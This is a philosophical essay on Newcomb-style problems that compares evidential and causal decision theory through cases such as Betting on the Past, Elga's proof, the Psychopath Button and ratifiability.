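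A better reason to doubt that they are good tests is that Omega can't give every kind of person the same problem. As a commenter on the 2017 post pointed out, someone who always takes one box can't be among those made on tails. If you want to compare two medical treatments, you don't let the patients' prospects determine which treatment they get. Here the coin determines both the choice and the money, so comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers doesn't show what the choice contributed.

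Yudkowsky and Soares try to rule out unsuitable tests by calling a problem fair when the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. The original version fails this condition because the coin determines what is in the box. The version with a simulation seems to pass, since the contents depend only on what the simulated person does. But people still can't use it to show that they would have done better with one theory than another, unless they could have reached a different conclusion.

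### Predicting and interfering

Thirty years before Treutlein's post, Talbott (1987), in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*, drew a distinction that helps here. In a standard problem, the predictor genuinely predicts the choice. In a non-standard one, she guarantees that her "predictions" come true by interfering, so that the agent chooses as she said he would. The two can produce identical records of success, but they have different causal structures:

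```
Predicting:    Make-up       -->  Choice
               Make-up       -->  Prediction  -->  Opaque box

Interfering:   "Prediction"  -->  Choice
               "Prediction"  -->  Opaque box
```

A genuine predictor bases its prediction on what the agent will choose, while an interfering predictor causes the agent to choose as predicted. Talbott argues that cases with a common cause, especially those in which genes influence a choice, are equivalent to cases with an interfering predictor. The smoking lesion causes both the cancer and the smoking, just as an interfering predictor causes both the empty box and the choice to take both boxes. Treutlein's original version has the same structure, with the coin in place of the prediction. His other version combines interference with genuine prediction, because Omega interferes when it creates you and predicts when it runs the simulation.

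Talbott also claims that causal and "epistemic" decision theories, when properly qualified, disagree only about standard problems. If so, the lesion and gene cases are no evidence against EDT, and people's views about smoking don't settle what they should do when someone has really predicted their choice.

One qualification that would produce agreement is to evaluate only what a person decides, as Ahmed did for a gene that acts after the decision. Suppose an interferer flips a coin and fills the box on heads. With probability k, she then forces you to take one box on heads and both on tails. Otherwise she leaves you alone and you do what you decided. Your decision doesn't depend on the coin, so the chance of the million is one half either way, and only the $1,000 is at stake:

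V(decide on one box) = $500,000 + 0.5k × $1,000

V(decide on both) = $500,000 + (1 − 0.5k) × $1,000

Deciding to take both boxes is better than deciding to take one by (1 − k) × $1,000. If k is 0.9, deciding on both is worth $500,550 and deciding on one is worth $500,450. Applied to decisions, EDT therefore favours both boxes, as CDT does, unless k is 1, when her decision makes no difference. Applied to acts, EDT would favour one box when k is 0.9. If people's decisions are evenly divided, 95% of those who take one box find the million, compared with 5% of those who take both, so EDT would value taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000.

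The same qualification deals with a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. Eve can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. She believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that if she ever took the $100, it would be because a ray had hit her, and she would lose $900 overall. So under EDT she takes the $1. But the ray changes what she does after she decides. Deciding to take the $100 is therefore no sign of a ray, and an evidentialist who evaluates decisions rather than actions can tell her to take it.

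Agreement is harder to reach if the interference affects the decision itself. Suppose the coin makes you find one side's arguments convincing, as Treutlein proposed. Your decision is then as good evidence of how the coin landed as your act is, and EDT again values one-boxing at $1,000,000. An evidentialist could try to evaluate a still earlier step that the coin doesn't affect, but perhaps no such step would count as deciding.

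In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern considers the view that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, free of the other causes in the case, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, someone in Newcomb's problem should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but should choose as if she were and take both boxes. This goes further than Talbott's view, which leaves the disagreement about standard problems in place.

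Calling a choice an intervention doesn't by itself stop it from being evidence, and Stern shows why with two weather forecasters. The first gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the second gives each a chance of 0.4. You know that one forecaster is right but have no idea which. Both treat the two events as independent, and you are sure that no cause connects them. Your probability for bad air is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your probability that the first forecaster is right should rise to two thirds, and your probability for bad air should rise to about 0.67.

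The coin has a similar effect. Its result fixes the contents of the box, so if you knew how it landed, your choice would give you no further evidence about them. But you don't know, and your chance of taking one box is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so you can infer the result from your choice. The correlation would disappear if your chance of taking one box were the same in both cases. Stern therefore proposes that when you make a genuine choice, the existing chances don't favour any option over another. By this standard, nobody Omega made ever makes a genuine choice between the boxes. Stern calls the idea commonsensical but naive, and leaves open whether we should accept it. It would exclude many ordinary choices, since people often have strong inclinations before they choose.

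### "But I have no choice"

Treutlein says that many people respond to his problem this way. They feel that if someone wrote their source code, they never had a choice. He answers that everyone is always in this situation, because physics determines how our brains work and what we do, and that knowing this doesn't help us decide anything.

Philosophers of free will use the same comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls this the manipulation argument. In its general form, a person manipulated into doing something isn't free or responsible, and a person whose act has ordinary determining causes doesn't differ from her in any relevant way, so that person isn't free or responsible either. Treutlein starts from the ordinary person, who does make choices, and concludes that Omega's creature makes them too. Both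 arguments work only if there is no relevant difference between the two cases, and that depends on how Omega made the creature.

Every decider's make-up comes from somewhere, whether genes, parents, teachers or Omega, so having causes can't be what separates Omega's creatures from agents who choose. If causes ruled out choice, decision theory would have nobody to advise. A commenter on the 2022 reply, *No, EDT did not get it right all along*, suggests a better test: whether we can imagine the agent asking us what to do and then doing it, as we usually can. A deterministic agent can pass this test, because what it hears is one of the causes of what it does. The commenter says Omega's creatures fail it because Omega has made them ignore whatever we tell them.

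That is true of some ways of making them but not of others. Here are three ways in which Omega could ensure that someone takes both boxes:

| What Omega installs | Does she do what she concluded? | Could a good reason change her choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that moves her hand | Not always | No |
| A rule that makes any argument for two boxes convincing | Yes | No |
| CDT as her way of reasoning | Yes | Yes, if it concerns what her act would cause |

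The rule moves her hand without involving her deliberation. Her thinking about the boxes therefore has no effect on what she takes, and no advice from a theory of choice could change her choice.

A woman with CDT is very different. She would pass the earlier test for the two-boxing gene, since she would leave the transparent box behind if it held a bill she had to pay. Omega ensured that she would take both boxes in this problem, but it did so by giving her a way of responding to reasons, as a persuasive teacher might have.

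The rule that makes arguments for two boxes convincing is harder to classify, because the agent still thinks, reaches a conclusion and acts on it. A nonsensical argument would have persuaded her just as well, though the process may seem to her like ordinary persuasion. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes philosophers who ask whether manipulation bypassed a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. Their concern is moral responsibility, but the same question applies to her capacity to assess arguments, which this rule bypasses. So her act must match her conclusion, and her conclusion must also depend on how good the reasons are.

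This only partly matches the dispute between EDT and CDT. The theories agree about someone whose hand a rule controls, because her decision is no evidence about the coin. They can disagree about the other two people, whose decisions may be their first evidence of how the coin landed. But if the woman with CDT knows that Omega installs EDT on heads and CDT on tails, and notices that she has been reasoning causally, she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

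## A past state that fixes the choice

Omega's coin settled the choices of only the people Omega made, but if the laws of nature are deterministic, the past settles everyone's choices. Laws are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at all times. So the complete state of the world at one moment, together with such laws, fixes what happens at every other moment.

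The widest category contains every state the world could have been in at noon on some day long ago from which the laws of nature lead to your raising your hand now. The actual state either belongs to this category or doesn't, and you can't do anything about that. Membership settles your choice as strictly as the coin did. But nobody could learn the position of every particle on that day and work out the consequences, so you will find out whether the actual state is in the category only by seeing what you do.

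### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Arif Ahmed uses this category to attack CDT. He constructs a case in which CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and concludes that CDT "stands refuted".

Let L be a system of deterministic laws that you are certain is true. Let H be the proposition that the world was once, in the distant past, in a state from which L leads to your raising your hand now. You must take one of two bets on H, and you choose between them by raising your hand or keeping it down. With the stakes from McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the payoffs are:

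| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Keep it down | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

CDT reaches its recommendation in three steps.

1. H is about the distant past, so nothing you do now influences it. Its probability, h, is therefore the same for both acts.
2. Raising your hand is worth h × $1 − (1 − h) × $10, or 11h − 10 dollars. Keeping it down is worth h × $10 − (1 − h) × $1, or 11h − 1 dollars.
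3. Keeping it down is worth $9 more whatever h is, so you should keep it down.

But if you keep your hand down, H must be false, because H and L together would have led you to raise it. You then lose $1. If you raise your hand, H must be true, and you win $1. The other two results in the table can't happen, just as the program twins could never choose differently from each other. EDT gives those results no weight and recommends raising your hand. Kment compares keeping it down to betting that you aren't taking that very bet.

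A causal theorist who has just lost her dollar can say that she would have lost $10 if she had raised her hand. This is true if the past would have been the same. But a world with the same past and a raised hand violates L, so it requires one of David Lewis's small miracles. In the causal models of *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), an intervention also changes the laws, which are the model's equations, while backtracking keeps the laws and changes the background conditions.

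Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed. On his account, if you had acted differently, the past would have differed in microscopic detail but looked the same to any ordinary observer. H would then have been true if you had raised your hand, so a version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals recommends raising it. Kment shows that the same problem arises for a different bet, on whether the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state to a particular act. Someone who always holds the laws fixed treats this as outside her influence, so she takes the losing side of the bet.

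### Betting on the laws

In a companion case, Ahmed makes the truth of L the thing at stake. You are very confident of L but not quite certain, and all you want is to say something true. Raising your hand affirms L and keeping it down denies L. It seems obvious that you should affirm what you believe, but on Lewis's account of counterfactuals CDT doesn't recommend it:

| The actual situation | If you affirmed L | If you denied L |
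|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will affirm it | You would be right | You would be right |
| L is true and you will deny it | You would be wrong | You would be wrong |
| L is false | You would be wrong | You would be right |

In the top row, L and the past lead to your affirming L. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and your denial would have been true. The middle row works the same way in reverse. The bottom row assumes that if L is false, it would have been false whatever you did. This assumption is true in nearly every such case. Denying L is therefore right whenever affirming it is, and sometimes when affirming it isn't. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that someone who takes this advice asserts something she is confident is false.

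Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that no small repair will help. He pairs the bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about the past, where the agent greatly wants H to be true and slightly prefers keeping her hand down. Keeping it down corresponds to taking both boxes. Elga thinks a causal theorist should want to affirm L in the first case and keep her hand down in the second. He proves that she can't do both if she evaluates each option by supposing that she takes it and averaging the values of the possible outcomes. EDT and the usual versions of CDT all evaluate options this way, and differ only in the kind of supposing involved.

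Write R for probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and K for probabilities on the supposition that you keep it down. Elga's algebra then comes down to four steps:

1. Affirming L is better than denying it only if R(L) > K(not L).
2. In the Newcomb case, keeping your hand down is better, however large the big prize is compared with the small one, only if R(H) ≤ K(H).
3. If you raise your hand and L is true, the past must have led to your raising it. So R(L) ≤ R(H).
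4. If you keep your hand down and H is true, L must be false. So K(H) ≤ K(not L).

Together these give

R(L) ≤ R(H) ≤ K(H) ≤ K(not L) < R(L)

and no number is smaller than itself.

This is no problem for evidentialists, who already reject step 2. Causal theorists have to give up something they like. Some follow Dorr and accept that the past depends non-causally on the choice. Adam Bales is somewhat sympathetic to the view that the choice influences the laws, which is less strange than it sounds if laws are only summaries of everything that happens, including your act. Others look for a theory that doesn't work by supposition, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both of the answers Elga wants but faces counterexamples. Elga finds each position viable and doesn't choose between them.

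### Acts that the past rules out

Both of Ahmed's cases involve bets that nobody would ordinarily be offered. But Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, treats the mere possibility of predetermined choices as a challenge for CDT. He calls this the predetermination problem, and it also arises in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine that you take both boxes, and the opaque box is empty. Taking one box is impossible in that state, so it has no outcome there and no value. But the case for two-boxing relies on giving a state you can't influence the same probability whichever act you are considering. CDT therefore gives this state a positive probability even when evaluating one-boxing. The expected value of one-boxing then includes a positive probability times an undefined value, which makes it undefined too,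 so CDT can't advise anyone who thinks her choice might be predetermined.

Solomon sees three ways out:

- **Assume that nothing has settled your choice.** The impossible combinations disappear and you take both boxes, but you may have to ignore good evidence that your choice is predetermined.
- **Give impossible combinations no weight.** The sums are then well defined, but you can no longer be sure of taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem.
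- **Give impossible combinations a value anyway**, by asking what would happen if you did the act in that state. This keeps two-boxing, but it leads to the losing side in Betting on the Past.

The middle option can turn a causal theorist into a one-boxer. Suppose you think there is a 45% chance that the past leads you to take one box, a 45% chance that it leads you to take both, and a 10% chance that it leaves the matter open. The predictor is always right when the past settles your choice, and otherwise the million is there half the time. To evaluate one-boxing, you set aside the 45% in which the past rules it out. The million is there in 50 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or 91%. The same method gives 5 out of 55, or 9%, for two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth about $909,000 and two-boxing about $92,000.

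### Setting aside outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, hope to drop the impossible combinations without paying that price. They describe Simone, who believes in determinism and is 99% sure of some proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false she loses $10. But she knows that this proposition and the laws together determine that she won't bet. On CDT the bet is worth about $9,900 to her, although she can't win the car unless the laws are false. Their theory, Selective CDT, has three steps:

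1. Set aside every combination of an act and a state that you know would break the laws.
2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the states that are left so that they add up to 1.
3. Work out causal values with those probabilities and choose the best act.

If Simone bets, the only remaining outcome is that she loses $10, so she should refuse. In Betting on the Past, raising your hand is worth $1 and keeping it down is worth −$1, so you should raise it.

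These are the figures an evidentialist would use. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they leave out the possibility that Simone wins the car because trying to win it would be futile, not because betting would be bad news. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would also be bad news, but no possibility has to be left out there, because someone could take both boxes and find the million without any law of nature being broken. So Selective CDT recommends taking both.

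Solomon doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's three steps always recommend taking both boxes. If the states included what the past had settled, as in the example with 45%, 45% and 10%, the steps would lead to one-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson avoid this with an ordinary predictor by allowing only states that specify how the outcomes depend on the acts, so a state need only specify what is in the box. But if you knew that the predictor had calculated your choice from the laws and the past and couldn't be wrong, taking both boxes and finding the million would break the laws, and the first step would remove that combination.

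Sandgren and Williamson also have to decide how sure you must be that an outcome would break the laws. On the strictest reading, you must be certain. Someone certain of L should then raise her hand, by a margin of $2, while someone with the slightest doubt should keep it down, by a margin of $9. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to this reading, and they consider a lower threshold. But they defend the strict reading by saying that a tiny doubt can turn something impossible into something possible. That is correct, but real people are never certain of the laws, so the theory would not help them on this reading.

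Other causal theorists, including Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, answer that Betting on the Past isn't a real decision. Sobel says the agent can't consistently think both acts are open to her. Joyce's version is more careful, since Sobel's would seem to rule out every decision in a deterministic world. Joyce thinks people in such a world can make a real decision about whether to carry an umbrella, because the value of carrying one doesn't depend on what the past determined. He thinks that when the payoffs do depend on what the past determined, the agent is only finding out what she will do.

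Against this, Sandgren and Williamson describe a choice between three acts in which each possible state rules out one of them:

| | State that rules out A | State that rules out B | State that rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain possible in every state, so the agent has a real choice even by Joyce's and Sobel's standards. If she is 80% sure of the state on the left and thinks the others equally likely, CDT values A at 80 and B and C at 9 each. But A yields 100 only in the left-hand state, where she can't do it. Selective CDT leaves out that result, so it values A at 0 and B and C at 10 each. It seems clear that she shouldn't choose A, and a theory that treats every such case as a non-decision can't explain why.

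### Judging an option by the facts it doesn't affect

Kment thinks CDT is wrong about why causes matter. In his example, you and Mary each have a button that makes the world better, but only the first press has any effect. Mary is certain to press hers this evening. If you press yours now, you will cause the improvement, but that is no reason to press it, because the improvement would happen anyway. He thinks what matters is how good things would be given all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect.

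In a deterministic world, those facts include the laws and the whole past, and only one of your options is compatible with them. Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If keeping your hand down is compatible with the past and with L, then H is false and you lose $1. If raising it is compatible with them, then H is true and you win $1. So you should raise it. More generally, the rule agrees with EDT on the assumption that such facts settle your choice, and with CDT on the assumption that they don't. Someone who is unsure which assumption is true should combine the two evaluations, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is.

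This explains Ahmed's verdicts without a special exception for outcomes that break laws. But it makes the advice in Newcomb's problem depend on a question about quantum mechanics, which a committed two-boxer might find odd. With the 45%, 45% and 10% from before, Kment's rule gives the same $909,000 for one box and $92,000 for two. If the chance that the past settled your choice is still divided equally between the two acts, taking one box is better as long as that chance is above about 0.2%. Kment accepts that he and other causal theorists disagree about some Newcomb problems. He argues that we have independent reasons to restrict the principle that you should never choose an act that does worse in every state.

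### Laws as predictors

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) defends CDT without changing its recommendations in Newcomb problems. It treats a deterministic law, L, as a predictor. H amounts to L's prediction that you will raise your hand, and you learn what the prediction was as you make up your mind.

She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left the woman $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. At first the woman thinks it 75% likely that she will stay, and so 75% likely that the money is in Hoboken. Staying has a causal value of $7.50, and going $3.75. But if she sets off anyway, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected this. By the time she is sure she is going, going has a causal value of $15 and staying has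 a causal value of zero.

Elga's proof assumes that you use the same probabilities in both of his problems. According to Fusco, you may start with the same probabilities, but the prizes will lead you to change them in different ways by the time you act. You come to believe that L predicted a raised hand when you bet on the laws, and that it predicted a lowered one in the Newcomb problem. If you face both problems at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem. Suppose that being right about L pays $2,000 and keeping your hand down pays $1,000. Keeping it down is then no longer better in every state, so CDT doesn't require it, and if you raise your hand you will end up confident that you chose well.

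This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why you should affirm L. McNamara derives CDT's preference for denying L from Lewis's account of counterfactuals, and the derivation works whatever your probabilities are, so changing them can't undo it. To affirm L, a woman who has nearly decided to raise her hand must think that if she kept it down, the past would have been different rather than the laws. Fusco takes the verdict about L for granted and says that her theory needn't settle which would have been different. Her reply also doesn't help someone who agrees with Ahmed about Betting on the Past. Keeping your hand down has the higher causal value there whatever you believe, so on Fusco's theory you keep it down and lose the dollar.

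### What the problem makes you hold fixed

McNamara also keeps CDT's central idea but replaces Lewis's account of counterfactuals. In his account, the facts we hold fixed when we ask what would have happened depend on the conversation. He borrows an old example: if Caesar had fought in Korea, would he have used nuclear weapons or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether people are thinking about modern weapons or those of Caesar's day.

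McNamara argues that decision problems do something similar. Each one raises a question, and you hold its answer fixed when you work out what each option would lead to. The question has to be about something your act doesn't influence, and each possible answer has to leave every option open. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, and if you hold the answer fixed, you should affirm L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, and you should take both boxes.

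Betting on the Past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, and holding the answer fixed favours keeping your hand down. But suppose you are almost certain of L. You could equally well describe the bets like this, as Ahmed himself agrees:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Keep it down | Lose $1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

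If you hold fixed which of these three columns you are in, you should raise your hand. You can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because H and L together leave only one act possible. McNamara proposes holding fixed only what the questions have in common, which here is nothing. His formula then gives the same values as EDT, about $1 for raising your hand and about −$1 for keeping it down.

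Of these replies, McNamara's comes closest to giving causal theorists everything they want. It avoids Elga's proof by supposing an act in different ways in different problems, an approach that Elga had thought worth exploring. But Elga also warned that it would be hard to say in general which way to suppose, especially in problems that mix the two kinds of bet, and the same difficulty comes up in Newcomb's problem. McNamara denies that "Is the predictor right?" is a second question there, because holding the answer fixed would mean changing the past to fit the choice, and because in a real Newcomb problem you believe you have the power to make the prediction wrong. This is reasonable if the predictor studies your character. If the predictor instead calculates your choice from L and the past, the million is in the box exactly when H is true. By McNamara's own method you could then ask whether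 L is true, as in Betting on the Past, and you would end up taking one box.

### Doubts about Ahmed's verdict

All of this assumes that something is wrong with losing the dollar. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, isn't convinced, and suspects that the way Ahmed presents the bet makes his verdict look more obvious than it is. Ahmed first presents it as a bet on whether the past causes you to act a certain way. That proposition means little more than that you will act that way and not by chance. You can make it true or false by acting, so it poses no problem for CDT.

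In a very similar case, you are certain of determinism and can bet on whether the past and the true laws, whatever they are, determine that you will raise your hand. Brian Hedden uses a case of this sort against CDT. McNamara replies that each option then has only one possible result, so CDT can recommend the better one. Schwarz also asks how anyone would settle the bet. If the bookmaker just looks at your hand, your winnings depend on what you do and not on the distant past, so you should raise it.

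CDT recommends keeping your hand down only if H is strictly about the ancient state of the world and the payoff depends on that state. In that version, Schwarz leans slightly towards CDT's answer. H is in effect a prediction that you will raise your hand. It would be good news if the world had been in the state H describes ten thousand years ago, but you have no control over whether it was, and nobody could praise you for bringing about that state by raising your hand.

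Sandgren and Williamson call people who accept this die-hard causalists, and ask them why anyone should choose an act that can turn out better only if the laws are broken. A die-hard can reply that flawless predictors already raise this question, and that two-boxers have come to accept it. But she can't give the same reply about the bet on the laws, where Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that you should affirm what you have strong evidence for. Schwarz considers this the real challenge to CDT. He tentatively suggests that in both cases there may be no fact about what you should do, because it isn't defined what supposing the other act would involve.

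### Whether the past causes the choice as a gene does

We can test whether a gene causes a choice by imagining the gene changed and everything else left alone. A complete state of the world passes only part of this test. If yesterday's state had been one that leads, by the laws of nature, to a lowered hand, you would have kept your hand down. But a complete state includes everything, so there is nothing else to hold constant and nobody outside it who could change it. It causes your choice only because it contains things that do, including your genes, your upbringing and what you were thinking about at noon.

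As Schwarz notes, spelling out H properly would take a list of possible states joined by "or", so H is not a state in this sense. The states on the list may have nothing in common except that L leads from each of them to a raised hand. In some you raise it because Ahmed has persuaded you, and in others because a wasp has landed on your sleeve. H is therefore more like a type defined by the choice than like a gene, because it groups causes by what they lead to. Unlike such a type, H doesn't guarantee the choice by definition, since the same past could have led to a lowered hand if the laws were different.

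The past normally settles your choice through your own reasoning about the payoffs, but some philosophers still conclude that you have no real choice. Their best-known argument, the Consequence Argument, is that nobody has any say over the past or the laws, and these together entail what we do, so we have no say over what we do. Stalnaker (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Compatibilism, and Rational Choice*, sees a parallel between this argument and the puzzle about counterfactuals, and thinks both give us reason to examine more closely how we use counterfactuals in practical reasoning. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, offers an account on which, if you had chosen differently, neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have had to be different.

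The entailment also runs from the choice to the past. Given L, your raising your hand entails H, and a complete state of the world tomorrow would fix everything that happened yesterday. So entailment can't make the past a cause of the choice. If it did, the choice would also cause the past, and almost nobody believes that. Even Dorr, who thinks the past would have been slightly different if you had acted differently, doesn't think your act would have caused the difference. The difference would also be useless, because on his account only scattered microscopic details would vary with your act, and history would otherwise look the same. By raising your hand, you could make it true that the world was in one of the states on the list, but you couldn't save someone from drowning in 1900.

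## Choices that change what the chooser believes about herself

A chooser may learn something about her category from noticing which act she leans towards. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't matter to a causal theorist, who takes both boxes whatever her category is. In other problems the category determines which act has the better effects. What she learns can then give her a reason to lean the other way, and her deliberation may never settle.

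### The Psychopath Button

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Andy Egan (2007), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die. He thinks he probably isn't one, but he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the payoffs these values:

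| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul isn't a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Pressing wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, so on CDT he uses the same probability c of being one for both acts. Pressing is then worth 10(1 − c) − 90c, or 10 − 100c, which is better than doing nothing if c is below 0.1. If c is 0.01, pressing is worth 9. On EDT, pressing is worth about −90, because it would show Paul that he is almost certainly about to die.

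Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because it means choosing the act you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He also describes Mary, who is thinking of shooting Alfred. She has practised and believes she would probably hit him. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it and miss. Unlike the smoking lesion, Mary's lesion does harm only if she shoots, so whether she has it matters a great deal to her choice. CDT ignores what an act reveals in both cases, which Egan thinks is right for smoking but wrong for shooting. He admits that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, but says nearly everyone agrees that it is irrational for Paul to press.

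Schwarz replies that Paul can't stay confident that he isn't a psychopath while deciding to press. For simplicity, suppose Paul regards pressing as a certain sign that he is a psychopath and doing nothing as a certain sign that he isn't. His probability of being one is then the same as his probability of pressing:

| Probability that he will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
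|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | −20 |
| 99% | 99% | −89 |

Doing nothing is always worth 0. When Paul's inclination to press is below 10%, pressing looks better than that, so he becomes more inclined to press. Above 10% it looks worse, so he becomes less inclined. The two acts look equally good only at 10%. Schwarz concludes that CDT recommends being undecided, with a 10% inclination to press, rather than pressing. He suggests that some process below the level of Paul's reasons then selects the act.

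Ahmed objected to this kind of answer by adding a second button, B. Pressing B has the same effect as pressing the original button, A, but it carries a small fee and isn't evidence of psychopathy. If the choice is between B and nothing, everyone agrees that Paul should press B. If he must press A or B, a causal theorist has to prefer A because it is cheaper. Since A is better than B and B is better than nothing, it seems to follow that A is better than nothing. Schwarz answers that the value of A differs between the problems. Someone who follows CDT and must press one of the buttons expects to press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath, and A is worth −90 to him. When he can also do nothing, A is worth 0.

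This is a good answer to Ahmed's argument, but it leaves Paul with one chance in ten of pressing the button and dying. If pressing goes with psychopathy, people in his undecided state average 0.1 × −90 = −9, while people who do nothing get 0. A causal theorist can reply, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that the people who do nothing aren't psychopaths and would each have gained 10 by pressing. *Smokers and psychos*, by Ahmed (2010), and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* both hold that the button poses no problem for someone who already accepts what causal theorists say about Newcomb problems. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that some of our reluctance to press may come from risk aversion. At the 10% mark the two acts have equal expected value, but only pressing could kill Paul, so a risk-averse person would not press.

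### Whether a choice still looks best once made

Richard Jeffrey had already proposed a test for choices that undermine themselves. He called a decision ratifiable if the act would still look best, by the probabilities you would have once you had finally decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal value that B would have for someone who had learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

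U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the test gives these results for Newcomb's problem and the button:

| Decision | Value of that act | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Press | −90 | 0 | No |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | No |

Jeffrey hoped that the test would let an evidentialist take both boxes without any appeal to causes. He later conceded that it doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. The test probably doesn't avoid causes either. As Skyrms points out, applying it requires a list of states that the acts don't influence, which takes causal judgement to draw up.

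Ratifiability also doesn't always single out one act. In Skyrms's example, a demon has predicted which of two acts an agent will do. If the prediction is correct, she gets a reward of 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, as in Fusco's story of the free bus. If she starts out 90% sure that she will do the first act, its causal value is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2, so she may choose the first act and get the smaller reward. If she followed EDT, she would choose the second act and get the larger one.

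Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older case like his, Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. A man will die if he is in the same city as Death at midnight, and Death, a good predictor, has already chosen between Damascus and Aleppo. Deciding on either city gives the man evidence that the other would be safer. If he can toss a coin whose result Death can't foresee, tossing it is ratifiable and gives him an even chance of survival.

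Ahmed turned this into another objection to CDT by having a merchant charge a small fee for the coin. If p is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus and his life is worth 10, then going to Aleppo is worth 10p, staying is worth 10(1 − p), and tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. At least one of the first two is always worth 5 or more, so CDT never recommends paying, although a man who doesn't pay will very probably die. Lu replies in *On Dicing with Death* that a Death who foresees every choice but not a coin toss needs some explanation, and that it is less clear the man should pay once we consider how this might work.

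Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose measuring how ratifiable an act is by taking its value and subtracting the value of the other act, with both values calculated on the assumption that you have decided on the first. For Paul, pressing scores −90 and doing nothing scores −10, so he should do nothing. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores −$1,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The measure gives the answers most causal theorists want in both cases. Jack Spencer objects that it sometimes forbids the act an agent will do, even when, given that she will do it, that act has better prospects than every other.

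Skyrms also considers a chooser who is certain that she will end up doing whatever has the highest causal value, and who knows how she would break a tie. He proves that she must already be certain that she will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem she therefore gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so EDT can't assign it a value. The tickle defence risked the same problem. If nothing is ratifiable, as with the button, nobody can have this much self-knowledge, which Skyrms says "flirts with paradox".

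### Doing the opposite of the prediction

A commenter on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* suggested an agent who works out what Omega predicts she will do and then does the opposite.

Suppose the predictor tells her its prediction. If it announces one box, she takes both, and if it announces both, she takes one. No announcement can come true, however much the predictor knows about her. Her choice is still predictable, because it depends on the announcement in a perfectly regular way. A predictor could tell her that it expects one box, write "both boxes" on a hidden card, and be right about what she does.

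If nobody tells her the prediction, she has to work it out herself. The commenter compares this with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. In the discussion, Unknowns had tried to prevent this by forbidding the players to read their own code. The commenter answered that a player could still contain and run a routine equivalent to the predictor's.

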